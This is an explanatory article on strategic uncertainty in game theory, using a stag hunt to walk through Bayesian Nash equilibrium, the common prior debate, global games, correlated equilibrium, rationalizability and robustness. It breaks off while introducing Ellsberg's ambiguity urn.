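# Strategic uncertainty in games: robust and ambiguity-based alternatives to Bayesian equilibrium with common priors

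## What strategic uncertainty is, and how Bayesian equilibrium resolves it

Strategic uncertainty is a player's uncertainty about the actions the other players will choose. It arises when people must act without seeing one another's choices and the result for each depends on what all of them do. Depositors face it when they wonder whether others are about to withdraw their money from the bank, and firms face it when they set prices at the same time. The standard analysis goes back to John Harsanyi, who in the late 1960s showed how to represent everything the players do not know about a game by one probability distribution that they all share. In the resulting solution, called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player's plan is the best available given the shared distribution and the other players' plans. This leaves little room for strategic uncertainty, because by definition each player correctly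 predicts how the others will act on what they know. Since the late 1980s, economists and operations researchers have developed alternatives for players who cannot reduce the others' behaviour to a single distribution.

### A stag hunt

A game consists of a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Payoffs are utilities, numbers scaled so that a player choosing between gambles prefers the one with the higher expected payoff.

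In the *Discourse on Inequality*, Rousseau described hunters who need one another to catch a stag but who will each run after a passing hare. Game theorists have turned this passage into a game in which two hunters must each choose, without communicating, whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching the stag takes both hunters, while either can catch a hare alone. The game is symmetric, and one hunter's payoffs are as follows.

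| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

A conjecture is a player's belief about what the others will do, and a best response to it is an action that maximizes expected payoff given that belief. Suppose a hunter's conjecture is that the other will hunt stag with probability p. Stag then has an expected payoff of 4p, while Hare gives 3 whatever the other does, so Stag is a best response only if p is at least 3/4. A hunter who thinks the other is twice as likely to hunt stag as not expects 2.67 from Stag, so Hare is the best response.

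In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the strategies the others actually use. Both hunters choosing Stag is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to Hare would get 3 instead of 4. Both choosing Hare is another, since a hunter who switched to Stag would get 0 instead of 3. The third equilibrium uses mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over a player's actions. If each hunter chooses Stag with probability 3/4, Stag and Hare both have an expected payoff of 3, so neither hunter can gain by changing the odds. This equilibrium is poor because both hunters choose Stag with probability only 9/16, and one hunts stag alone with probability 6/16.

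According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), some theorists interpret a mixed strategy as a real act of randomizing, while others interpret it as the opponents' uncertainty about a choice the player has already made. On the second interpretation, 3/4 is the conjecture at which a hunter is indifferent between Stag and Hare, a threshold that matters throughout the theory of this game. A higher conjecture makes Stag strictly better, and a lower one makes Hare strictly better.

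In all three equilibria, each hunter's conjecture agrees with the other's strategy. Nash equilibrium assumes this agreement as well as the hunters' rationality, and rationality alone does not produce it. The payoffs also do not settle which equilibrium the hunters will reach. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, point out that the two pure equilibria are both strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone is strictly worse off. They add that strict equilibria survive all the established refinements of Nash's concept.

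### Strategic uncertainty and payoff uncertainty

Each hunter knows both hunters' payoffs, and knows that the other knows them, but neither can be sure what the other will do. The stag hunt therefore has strategic uncertainty without payoff uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the rules or payoffs of the game. A hunter who sees the other already at the post but does not know the stag's size has payoff uncertainty without strategic uncertainty.

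The distinction is common in the literature, though the names vary. Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, separate uncertainty about opponents from uncertainty about one's own payoff function. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* contrasts the attributes of opposing players with their strategic intentions. A thought experiment by the economist Lawrence Summers, which Morris and Shin (2002) take as their starting point in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*, shows that players can be uncertain about what others will do even when everyone knows the payoffs. Summers asked an audience to imagine that each of them had lent him $10. A lender who stays in earns $1 if he remains solvent and loses the $10 if he does not, and a lender who withdraws neither gains nor loses. If a single withdrawal is enough to bankrupt him, it is an equilibrium for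 everyone to stay, but Summers did not expect a roomful of lenders to reach it, because somebody would reason that somebody else would be cautious.

### Harsanyi's construction

In most real situations the players lack facts about the game as well. Suppose two competing firms don't know each other's costs. The first firm's price depends on what its managers expect the second firm's payoffs to be, what they think the second firm expects the first firm's payoffs to be, what they think the second firm thinks they expect, and so on without end. Modeling this directly would require a probability distribution over payoffs, then a distribution over such distributions, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, found a way to replace this whole hierarchy with a single distribution.

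A variant of the stag hunt shows how it works. Suppose either hunter may have gone without breakfast, and each knows whether he has eaten but not whether the other has. A sure hare is worth 5 to a hungry hunter and 3 to one who has eaten.

Harsanyi first represents all of a player's private information as the player's type. Here there are two types, ordinary and hungry. In general, a type covers a player's payoffs, resources and beliefs. Harsanyi showed that it can also cover ignorance about which actions a player has available, because an action the player cannot take is equivalent to one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it.

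The common prior is a probability distribution over all combinations of types, and every player knows this distribution. The types are drawn from it before play begins. Suppose both hunters are ordinary with probability 0.7, both are hungry with probability 0.1, and each of the two cases with one hungry hunter has probability 0.1. Harsanyi suggested thinking of the prior as the estimate of an outside observer who has all the information the players share but none of their private information.

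Each player then learns his or her own type and conditions the prior on it. An ordinary hunter knows that either both hunters are ordinary (prior probability 0.7) or only the other is hungry (0.1), and so believes that the other is ordinary with probability 0.7/0.8, or 7/8. A hungry hunter believes that the other is ordinary with probability 0.1/0.2, or 1/2. Their beliefs differ only because they have different information.

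A strategy is now a rule that assigns an action to each type the player might have been, rather than a single action. An example is "Stag if ordinary, Hare if hungry."

A hungry hunter always chooses Hare, because its payoff of 5 is higher than any payoff from Stag. If ordinary hunters choose Stag, each expects 7/8 × 4 = 3.5, more than the 3 from Hare, so "Stag if ordinary, Hare if hungry" is an equilibrium. "Always Hare" is also an equilibrium. If the chance that the other hunter is ordinary were 2/3, the first equilibrium would disappear, because Stag would give an ordinary hunter an expected payoff of at most 2.67.

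For two players the general definition is short. Write t₁ and t₂ for the types, p for the common prior, s₁ and s₂ for the strategies and u₁ for the first player's payoff. The strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for every type t₁ that can occur and every action a₁,

Σ p(t₂ | t₁) · u₁(s₁(t₁), s₂(t₂); t₁, t₂) ≥ Σ p(t₂ | t₁) · u₁(a₁, s₂(t₂); t₁, t₂),

where both sums run over the second player's types, and if the matching condition holds for the second player. With more players, t₂ and s₂ stand for the types and strategies of all the others. The left side is the expected payoff from following the strategy, and the right side is the expected payoff from any other action. Harsanyi's lottery turns a game in which players do not know the rules into one in which they know the rules but have not seen an early move, and game theorists already knew how to handle such games. The sequel, *Games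 with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, contains the proof that the Nash equilibria of the converted game correspond exactly to the Bayesian equilibria of the original.

### What the players have to know

The definition requires the players to know the entire prior. To predict the other hunter's behaviour, an ordinary hunter has to work out what a hungry hunter would believe, and that depends on the probabilities of cases the ordinary hunter knows have not occurred.

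The players must also know one another's strategies. In the inequality, the first player's payoff depends on s₂, the rule the second player actually follows, with no probability distribution over alternative rules. The first player may be unsure what the second will do, but only because the second player's type is uncertain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player in a Bayesian game who learned the others' payoffs would be certain, and correct, about their choices. The entry adds that this is a convention among users of Harsanyi's formalism, and that the formalism itself allows other kinds of uncertainty. A player who had to learn all this from experience would need to learn both the distribution of chance's move and the opponents' strategies. *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1996) bases its analysis on this point.

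In the original stag hunt each hunter has only one type, so the prior plays no role, the inequality reduces to the condition for a Nash equilibrium, and only the second demand matters. The definition excludes a hunter who cannot tell whether the other will play the stag or the hare equilibrium. Some decision theorists have thought that rationality does not require such certainty. Kadane and Larkey argued in 1982 that a rational player only has to choose the best action given his or her own beliefs about the opponent, wherever those beliefs come from.

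### The case for the standard approach

Real players may not share a prior, but assuming that they do gives each player a single distribution. Every action then has one expected payoff, so a player can always rank any two actions. Without that distribution, a hunter knows only that Stag's payoff is between 0 and 4, and needs a further rule to compare it with Hare's 3. One such rule considers only the payoff each action guarantees, which favours Hare. The model also makes precise predictions about when cooperation breaks down. In the breakfast example, cooperation breaks down when the chance of meeting an ordinary hunter falls below 3/4.

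Economists can also derive strategic uncertainty within the standard model from small private errors about payoffs, and the derivation selects one of the stag hunt's equilibria. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) introduced the global game, which they use for this derivation. In a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a class of games, and each player observes the draw with a little noise.

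In the hunters' version, the value of a hare, h, may be anything from well below 0 to well above 4, with every value equally likely beforehand. Each hunter looks around the forest and forms an estimate of h. The estimates are right on average, with independent errors. We then delete, round by round, any choice that is worse than its alternative whichever of the remaining choices the other hunter makes.

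A hunter whose estimate is above 4 hunts hare, since even a certain stag is worth less. If a hunter's estimate is exactly 4, the other's is equally likely to be higher or lower, because all values of h were equally likely. There is therefore at least an even chance that the other hunts hare, which makes Stag worth at most 2, against about 4 for Hare. The same reasoning, with slightly different odds, rules out Stag for estimates somewhat below 4. This lowers the boundary, and the argument applies again to a hunter whose estimate is exactly at the new one. Hare is strictly better there as long as the boundary is above 2, so the boundary keeps falling until it reaches 2. Similarly, a hunter whose estimate is below 0 hunts stag, and the same argument raises that boundary to 2. Each hunter therefore hunts hare if the estimate is above 2 and stag if it is below.

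In the original game a hare is worth 3. With small errors, both hunters' estimates will be close to 3, so both will choose Hare. Van Damme and Carlsson prove the result for hunts with any number of players, and the cutoff does not depend on the size of the errors.

The selected equilibrium is the one that Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten had called risk-dominant. In a game with two players and two actions, this is the equilibrium with the larger product of deviation losses, which are what each player would lose by abandoning it alone. Leaving the stag equilibrium costs a hunter 1 and leaving the hare equilibrium costs 3, so the products are 1 and 9. For a wide class of symmetric games such as this one, *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) shows that players can find the equilibrium action more simply by estimating the payoffs, treating every level of participation by the others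 as equally likely, and choosing the best action on that basis. Each hunter therefore assumes an even chance that the other comes, in which case Stag earns 2 on average and Hare earns 3, so the hunter chooses Hare.

Morris and Shin present this as a reconciliation between Harsanyi and critics such as Kadane and Larkey, since a player who starts from an agnostic belief about the others chooses the action equilibrium theory prescribes. However, that belief is usually wrong. It is accurate for a hunter whose estimate is exactly 2, but a hunter who estimates 3 with a tiny error is almost certain, in equilibrium, that the other will hunt hare.

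At the cutoff, however, the doubt does not go away as the errors shrink. Morris and Shin show this for a large population in which each person decides whether to contribute to a joint project, at a cost that differs slightly from person to person. Someone whose cost is exactly at the cutoff regards every possible proportion of contributors as equally likely, however small the differences in cost. In the limit, everyone's cost is the same and there is no uncertainty about payoffs, but the strategic uncertainty is unchanged. Morris and Shin also analyze a milder case that Summers described, in which he stays solvent unless more than a third of his lenders withdraw. Summers thought the good equilibrium was much more robust in this case, but in their analysis the lenders still run. If a project needs two thirds of the people to contribute, they do so only when the cost is below 1/3 of the prize,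 and for a lender who risks $10 to end up with $11, the cost is 10/11 of the prize.

Global games also relax one of the two demands that Bayesian Nash equilibrium places on players, since the argument about the hunters did not assume that either knew the other's strategy. It used only their rationality, their knowledge of each other's rationality, and the prior together with the distribution of errors. Those assumptions can still demand a lot of the players. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. After the first deletion, at 4, the upper boundary moves to 3.32, then 2.90, then 2.62, so a hunter who estimates 3 needs only a few rounds of reasoning to rule out Stag. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the same conclusion takes more than a dozen rounds. The better the players' information, the more steps they need. Van Damme and Carlsson concede that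 Rousseau credited the hunters with much less rationality than this, and the short-cut is the more plausible account of how anyone would reach the answer.

The result also depends on how the errors arise. In the global game, both hunters estimate the same quantity, so their information is correlated. Suppose instead that the value of a hare is known to be 3, but each hunter has a small, independent chance of finding an irresistible one, as in the breakfast example but without the correlation. The stag equilibrium then survives as long as that chance is at most 1/4. The hare equilibrium survives too, so this kind of uncertainty does not select between them. Van Damme and Carlsson write that the choice between the two kinds of uncertainty has to depend on the context.

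Some theorists would reject the selection of Hare. Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, so they chose an equilibrium that is better for everybody, as the stag equilibrium is. The supporting argument, which goes back to Thomas Schelling's work on tacit bargaining, is that the hunters know they would agree on Stag if they could speak, and can therefore coordinate on it without speaking. Van Damme and Carlsson find that this comes close to assuming collective rationality. They ask whether one would accept a bet that wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. They suspect many people would hesitate, even after talking with the stranger. The example is a stag hunt with steeper odds, since the stranger must accept with probability 9/10 for the bet to break even, and it seems to count against any rule that ignores risk.

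With more than two players, different criteria for riskiness can select different equilibria. Suppose three hunters are needed for the stag and a successful hunt still gives each of them a payoff of 4. The global game selects hare when a hare is worth more than 4/3. The cutoff is about 1.53 under Harsanyi and Selten's definition of risk dominance, and 1 and 2 under two other criteria that van Damme and Carlsson examine. All four criteria still select hare when it is worth 3, but if it were worth 1.4, the global game and the criterion with a cutoff of 1 would select hare while the other two would select stag.

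All of this assumes that the players know how accurate their estimates are. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, an investor receives an unfavorable signal of unknown accuracy and judges by the worst case, that the signal is certainly right. The investor therefore stays out, as if the signal were perfectly precise.

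## The common prior: the argument for it, the objections, and what is left without it

Harsanyi's construction gives all the players the same prior, and most economists have adopted this assumption without argument. Robert Aumann, however, argued in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) that rational people would have a common prior. He also noted that nearly all work on auctions, bargaining, insurance and securities trading assumes one.

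### The argument and its premises

The argument starts from the claim that probabilities, unlike tastes, are estimates that evidence can support well or badly, so people should base them on information. Two rational people who have always had the same information therefore have no reason to hold different probabilities. Most people have had different information, but we can go back, in fact or in imagination, to a stage before any of them had learned something the others had not, when their probabilities would have been the same. If each has since conditioned on what he or she learned, all their present beliefs come from one distribution, the common prior. They may still disagree, as an ordinary and a hungry hunter do about each other, but only because their information differs.

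Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities. Most economists use Leonard Savage's theory of subjective expected utility, in which a person's choices reveal both, and nothing in its axioms makes one person's probabilities agree with another's. Aumann had raised the same question and answered that one can sensibly ask an expert for probabilities but not for tastes, and that people criticize wishful thinking, which lets tastes distort probabilities. Other economists argue on practical grounds that a theorist who may pick a different prior for each person can explain any behaviour. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, finds this unconvincing, since a theorist who may pick a different utility function for each person has much the same freedom. Aumann seems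 right about tastes, but his reply shows only that information supports some probabilities better than others, not that a given body of information supports just one.

Harsanyi thought that rational people with the same information should often reach the same prior. He proposed criteria for choosing one, among them simplicity and the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to cases one has no reason to distinguish. Hédoin replies that even two buyers of the same lottery ticket can disagree about their chances if one of them doubts that the draw is fair. The difficulty is greater when the uncertain event is another person's choice. Suppose Ann uses Harsanyi's criteria to form a prior about what Bob will do. Bob's choice depends on his own prior, so the criteria help Ann only if Bob uses them too, and she may have no reason to think he does. In the stag hunt, a hunter who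 applies the principle of indifference to the other's choice gives Stag a probability of 1/2 and so hunts hare. If the other hunter comes from a village where everyone hunts stag, that estimate is too low. Hédoin finds it more plausible that people share a prior about social events because they belong to the same community. On that view, rationality alone does not justify the common prior assumption.

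Faruk Gul criticized the idea of an earlier stage in a 1998 comment, which a later collection reprinted as *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (2023). On one reading, the stage really happened, so the hunters once had the same information and each assigned probabilities to everything that would follow. But Savage's theory gives them no reason to have assigned the same probabilities, and each would have needed a probability for his own later choice, which is strange because he is the one who will make it. On the other reading, there was no such stage. All that exists is each hunter's present belief about the other's action, his belief about the other's beliefs, and so on, and the prior is only the theorist's notation for this hierarchy. Gul argues that an assumption about the notation then has no clear meaning, and neither does any conclusion that rests on it.

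Aumann replied that the stage can be hypothetical, as the situations in an axiomatic argument often are. He supported this with a theorem that covers every way information might be distributed among the players, including cases in which some or all of them know less than they do now. It assumes that, in every case, players with the same information have the same probabilities, and a player who learns more updates by Bayes' rule. The proof starts from the case in which nobody has private information, where everyone has the same distribution by the first axiom. The players then receive their information one at a time. Because each player only conditions the original distribution on that information, the original distribution is a common prior for the final case.

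For the hunters, this means imagining that neither yet knows whether he has eaten. Hédoin objects that the axiom about equal information already contains the common prior assumption, so the theorem will persuade nobody who doubted that assumption. The objection is fair, but the theorem does remove the need for a historical event, and it shows that a doubter must reject either Bayes' rule or the claim that equal information requires equal probabilities. Aumann saw no evidence that people could have the same information but different probabilities, with common knowledge of both. Hédoin thinks such people are easy to find, for example among those who bet on sport.

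Hanson (2006) argues for common priors by considering where priors come from. Someone who knows that his prior is unusual should have some view of how he came by it. Hanson shows that, to be consistent, he must believe that his own prior would have been different only if the chances of the relevant events had been different, while other people's priors vary for reasons unrelated to those chances. Two people who each believe this about themselves disagree about the origins of priors, so if they agree enough about the origins, they must have the same prior. The argument applies to someone who says that he simply happens to have a different prior, because such a prior would not have varied with the chances.

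### Agreeing to disagree

An event is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In 1976 Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal.

To prove this, let the first person's probability for the event be x and the second's y, and consider the smallest set of possible situations that is common knowledge between them. This set divides into pieces according to what the first person might know, and within each piece the first person's probability is x. The event's probability given the whole set, calculated from the prior, is an average of these equal numbers, so it is also x. Dividing the set according to what the second person might know gives y by the same calculation. Both calculations use the same prior and the same set, so x equals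 y.

The two hunters with the breakfast prior show why common knowledge matters. Suppose the first has eaten and the second has not. The first assigns probability 7/8 to both having eaten, and the second assigns it 0. Their probabilities can differ because the first does not know the second's. Once the second announces his probability, the first learns that the second is hungry, and his own probability falls to 0.

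Similarly, if two people share a common prior, it can never be common knowledge that each expects to gain from a bet between them. The converse also holds when the number of possible situations is finite. If no such bet exists, some common prior fits everyone's present beliefs. This equivalence gives the common prior assumption a meaning that does not depend on any earlier stage, which Gul found lacking when he read the prior as notation. But it does not explain why rational people should be unable to find such a bet.

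People often disagree openly, and investors trade shares because they differ about what the shares are worth. Hédoin treats such trade as evidence against the common prior, because a willingness to trade reveals an opinion, and people with a common prior should revise their own opinions in response until they no longer want to trade. This argument relies on Aumann's theorem, which needs more than a common prior. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) lists assumptions that Aumann's proof uses without stating them. Among them are common knowledge of which distribution the common prior is, common knowledge that everyone updates by conditioning, and common knowledge that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Traders who disagree might lack any of this common knowledge, or they might have different priors. *Public Disagreement* models people who differ in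 both priors and information to study how disagreement persists between social groups.

### From a common prior to equilibrium

Aumann's 1987 paper used the common prior to justify correlated equilibrium without assuming that players know one another's strategies. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions that meets one condition. If a mediator draws a combination from the distribution and tells each player only his or her own action, each player does best to follow the instruction, provided that the others follow theirs.

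In one of Aumann's examples, each of two players chooses whether to yield or to insist. They get 6 each if both yield and 0 each if both insist. Otherwise, the one who insists gets 7 and the other gets 2. The mediator picks one of the three combinations in which at least one player yields, each with equal probability. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or insist, and so expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from insisting. A player told to insist knows that the other will yield, and so gets 7 by insisting instead of 6 by yielding. Each player expects 5 overall, compared with 4⅔ in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

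Suppose the players have a common prior over everything relevant to the game, including the actions they will choose, and it is common knowledge that each maximizes expected payoff given his or her information. Aumann proved that the distribution of their actions is then a correlated equilibrium, even without a mediator. If an action is best for a player given each piece of information that would lead the player to choose it, it is also best on average over those pieces, which is all the definition requires.

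In the stag hunt, the theorem limits how often coordination can fail. A hunter who chooses Stag must think the other at least 3/4 likely to do so, which means that under the prior, both hunting stag is at least three times as likely as that hunter hunting stag alone. A hunter who chooses Hare must think the other at most 3/4 likely to choose Stag, which means that both hunting hare is at least a third as likely as that hunter hunting hare while the other hunts stag. If each hunter hunts stag alone with probability x, the probabilities of the four outcomes add up to at least 2x + 3x + x/3, so x is at most 3/16. Coordination therefore fails at most 3/8 of the time, and the mixed equilibrium reaches this limit.

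Without the common prior, the bound disappears. If the first hunter is certain that the second will hunt stag, and the second is certain that the first will hunt hare, the first hunts stag and is left alone with probability one. In the weaker notion that Aumann calls subjective correlated equilibrium, each player maximizes expected payoff under their own prior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, rational players always reach a correlated equilibrium in this broad sense, and the common prior makes it objective.

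Aumann shows how weak the subjective version is with a zero-sum game in which each player has one safe action and two risky ones. If both play safe, the row player wins 1 from the column player. If both play risky, the row player wins 9 when their actions match and loses 9 when they don't. Suppose the row player thinks the chance of a match is 2/3 and the column player thinks it is 1/3. Each then expects to gain 3 from playing risky, more than the 2 that the safe action would earn against a risky opponent, so both expect to profit even though their gains must add up to zero.

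### What the players must know for a Nash equilibrium

Nash equilibrium is a stronger condition than correlated equilibrium, and *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives conditions on players' knowledge that are sufficient for it. The paper treats a player's mixed strategy as the other players' conjecture about what that player will choose, and defines knowing something as assigning it probability 1.

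If two players each know both payoff functions, know that the other is rational, and know the other's conjecture, their conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, even without a common prior or common knowledge. Suppose the first hunter thinks the second is 90% likely to hunt stag, and the second knows this. Stag is the first hunter's only best response to that conjecture, so the second is certain that the first will choose it. The first knows that the second is certain, and knows that a rational hunter with that conjecture hunts stag. The first must therefore be certain that the second will hunt stag, which contradicts the 90%. The same reasoning rules out every pair of conjectures except those in the stag hunt's three Nash equilibria.

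With three or more players, these conditions are not enough for Nash equilibrium. Lo (1995), in *Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty*, points out that Nash equilibrium also requires any two players to agree about what a third will do, and each player to treat the others' choices as independent. Rational players need not meet either requirement. For example, a player might reasonably expect two opponents to behave alike because both are professors of economics, even if they have never met. Tan and Werlang give a three-player example in which the players' priors are common knowledge but the resulting play is not consistent with Nash equilibrium.

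Aumann and Brandenburger prove that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if the players have a common prior, the conjectures are common knowledge, and everyone knows the payoffs and that everyone is rational. One of their examples shows why the prior matters. Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails, and Rowena wins if they match while Colin wins if they do not. Matt can take a sure payoff of 2 or a bet that pays 3 if they match and 0 otherwise. Rowena and Colin each think the other is equally likely to choose heads or tails. Matt thinks so too, but he also thinks they will match with probability 3/4, so he values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. Everyone is rational and all of this is common knowledge, yet the conjectures do not form a Nash equilibrium, because in equilibrium Rowena and Colin would choose independently and the bet would be worth only 1.5. A common prior rules out the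 example because, by the agreement theorem, two people with the same prior cannot have common knowledge that Rowena's probability of a match is 1/2 and Matt's is 3/4.

All of these conditions assume that the players know one another's conjectures, whether there are two players or more, but none explains how they come to know them. Aumann and Brandenburger offer one example, though they do not want to make too much of it. A woman buying a car knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, so she knows his conjecture about her. The example works because the salesman meets many customers and treats her as a typical one. Two strangers in a forest have no such statistics, and neither do the parties to a one-time negotiation. Long experience of the same game is another possible source of this knowledge, but it raises other problems.

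### Rationalizability

If we drop the common prior and the requirement that conjectures be correct, we can still assume that each player has a single probability distribution over the others' actions and that the players' rationality is common knowledge. These assumptions give rationalizability, which Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced independently in 1984.

An action is rationalizable if it survives repeated elimination. The first round deletes every action that is not a best response to any conjecture about the other players' actions. Each later round deletes every remaining action that is not a best response to any conjecture that gives probability only to actions still in the game, and the process stops when a round deletes nothing. With more than two players, the definition must also specify whether a conjecture may treat the others' choices as correlated. Bernheim and Pearce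 required independence, while Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel, in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, also consider correlated conjectures. They take rationalizability to be what common knowledge of rationality implies, and they show that it is equivalent to a form of subjective correlated equilibrium.

In some versions of the stag hunt, the elimination leaves each hunter only one strategy. Suppose both hunters know that the first has missed breakfast, so that a sure hare is worth 5 to him. Stag is then never a best response for him, so the first round deletes it. The second hunter must now expect the first to hunt hare, so the second round deletes Stag for the second hunter too. The global game in the previous section works the same way, except that the elimination runs over estimates of a hare's value.

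In the original stag hunt, with a hare worth 3 to both, no action is eliminated. Each action is a best response to some conjectures, so both survive the first round, and because the game is unchanged, they survive every later round too. All four combinations are possible, including the one in which a hunter waits for the stag alone. That hunter can justify his choice at every level, since he expects the other to hunt stag because he thinks the other expects him to, and so on. The other can justify hunting hare with an equally consistent chain of reasoning in which both hunt hare.

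Kadane and Larkey would not see this as a defect. For a subjectivist, another person's choice is an uncertain event like tomorrow's weather, and a player estimates its probability from evidence such as the other's reputation or past conduct. An argument that the other will play an equilibrium is more evidence, which may be strong or weak. On this view, a hunter who has always seen the other hunt hare should hunt hare too, even though it is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag.

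Aumann replies that the subjectivist theory predicts too little. In any two-person game without weakly dominated actions (actions that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse), there is a subjective correlated equilibrium in which both players give positive probability to every outcome. In another, each player expects nearly the highest payoff in the game. The stag hunt has no weakly dominated actions, so a theorist who knows only its payoffs cannot rule anything out. Hellman notes that economists often justify the common prior by claiming that anything is possible without it. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes this and aims to show that models with different priors still have definite consequences.

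The complaint also concerns the theorist more than the player. A hunter who has a conjecture knows what to do. A theorist who asks the hunters for their conjectures, or infers them from earlier choices, can also make a definite prediction and test it against the hunters' behaviour. The complaint is strongest when nobody can observe beliefs, as is usual in applied economics.

The common prior does not always give a definite prediction either. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both cooperate. Players care to some degree about each other's payoffs, and each has a personal and possibly mistaken belief about how much the other cares. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 4, mutual defection pays each 3, and a lone defector gets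 5 while the other gets 0. A player who values the other's payoff at half his own should cooperate only if the other is at least 2/3 likely to cooperate, so two such players in effect face a stag hunt. Hashidate finds that the right beliefs can sustain cooperation even when people are on average only weakly altruistic. When the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to defect, the game can also have both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium, even if the players share one correct prior.

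### Robust predictions and robust choices

An analyst may accept that the players have a common prior and still not know what information they have received since. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris studied this case in *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium and the Comparison of Information Structures in Games* (2016). The analyst knows the payoffs, the prior over the facts that affect them, and the least that the players might know. A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a rule by which an imaginary mediator, who knows those facts, recommends to each player an action that the player wants to take. Bergemann and Morris proved that these rules describe exactly the outcomes that can occur in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, whatever additional information the players may have.

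Suppose there is a stag in the forest with probability 1/2, and that Stag pays 0 if there is none. Hunters with no further information never hunt stag in equilibrium, since a joint hunt is worth only 2. Hunters who know whether there is a stag can hunt it together whenever it is there, which is half the time. They can hunt together more often if they both hear a rumour whenever there is a stag, and also one time in three when there is not. A hunter who hears the rumour thinks a stag is 3/4 likely, which is just enough to go, so they hunt stag together with probability 2/3. No other information can raise this figure, because a hunter goes only when he thinks a stag is at least 3/4 likely, and since a stag is there half the time, he can go at most 2/3 of the time. The analyst can therefore predict that joint stag hunts will happen between zero and two thirds of the time. If payoffs are certain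 and the players may have any information, the Bayes correlated equilibria are the correlated equilibria, and the bound of 3/8 on hunters left alone is a prediction of the same kind. If the analyst does not assume a common prior either, only rationalizability is left.

In *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (1997), Atsushi Kajii and Morris start from an equilibrium of a game with known payoffs. They consider every game in which, with probability close to 1, each player knows that his or her payoffs are the original ones. The equilibrium is robust if every such game has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which the players behave almost as they did in the original.

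The stag equilibrium fails this test. Suppose chance draws a whole number, which is 0 with probability 1/1000, and each later number is slightly less likely than the one before. The first hunter is hungry only if the number is 0, and he always knows whether it is. If it is not 0, he learns only that it is 1 or 2, or 3 or 4, and so on. The second hunter learns only that it is 0 or 1, or 2 or 3, and so on. If the second hunter learns that it is 0 or 1, 0 is more likely, so the first is probably hungry and hunting hare, and the second hunts hare too. If the first learns that it is 1 or 2, 1 is more likely, so the second is probably hunting hare, and the first does the same. The same reasoning applies to each later number in turn, so both hunters always hunt hare, although there is only one chance in a thousand that either is hungry.

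The hare equilibrium passes the test because contagion from Hare to Stag cannot spread far. An ordinary hunter gives up Hare only if the other is more than 3/4 likely to have done so already. When a hunter switches in a new group of situations, the other must already have switched in more than 3/4 of that group, measured by probability. The group therefore adds less than a third as much probability as this overlap contains. If unusual payoffs occur with probability ε, there is always an equilibrium in which both hunt hare with probability at least 1 − 1.5ε. For games with two players and two actions, the robust equilibrium is in general the risk-dominant one, as in a global game. This agreement is reassuring, but Kajii and Morris found games with three players in which no equilibrium is robust.

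The word "robust" here describes the theorist's prediction. Every hunter in these models still has one probability distribution over what the other will do and maximizes expected payoff against it. A player who cannot form such a distribution needs a robust choice, one that does reasonably well whatever the others do. The robust prediction and the robust choice can differ. Suppose a hare is worth only 1. Stag is then a best response whenever the other is at least 1/4 likely to hunt stag, so the robust equilibrium in Kajii and Morris's sense is for both to hunt stag. A hunter who cares only about the payoff he can guarantee hunts hare, because hare guarantees 1 and stag guarantees 0.

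## How a player can choose without a single probability

A hunter who cannot settle on one probability for the other's choice still has to choose what to hunt. The rules for such choices come from decision theory, which studies one person facing an uncertain world, and economists developed most of them in response to an example by Daniel Ellsberg. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described situations in which many reasonable people do not act as if they had probabilities for events, and do not wish to. He called the information in such situations ambiguous.

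### The three-color urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. A person first chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
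| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People most often bet on red rather than black, and on black or yellow rather than red or yellow. In both cases they choose the bet with known odds. Red wins with probability 1/3, while black could win with any probability from 0 to 2/3. Black or yellow wins with probability 2/3, while red or yellow could win with any probability from 1/3 to 1.

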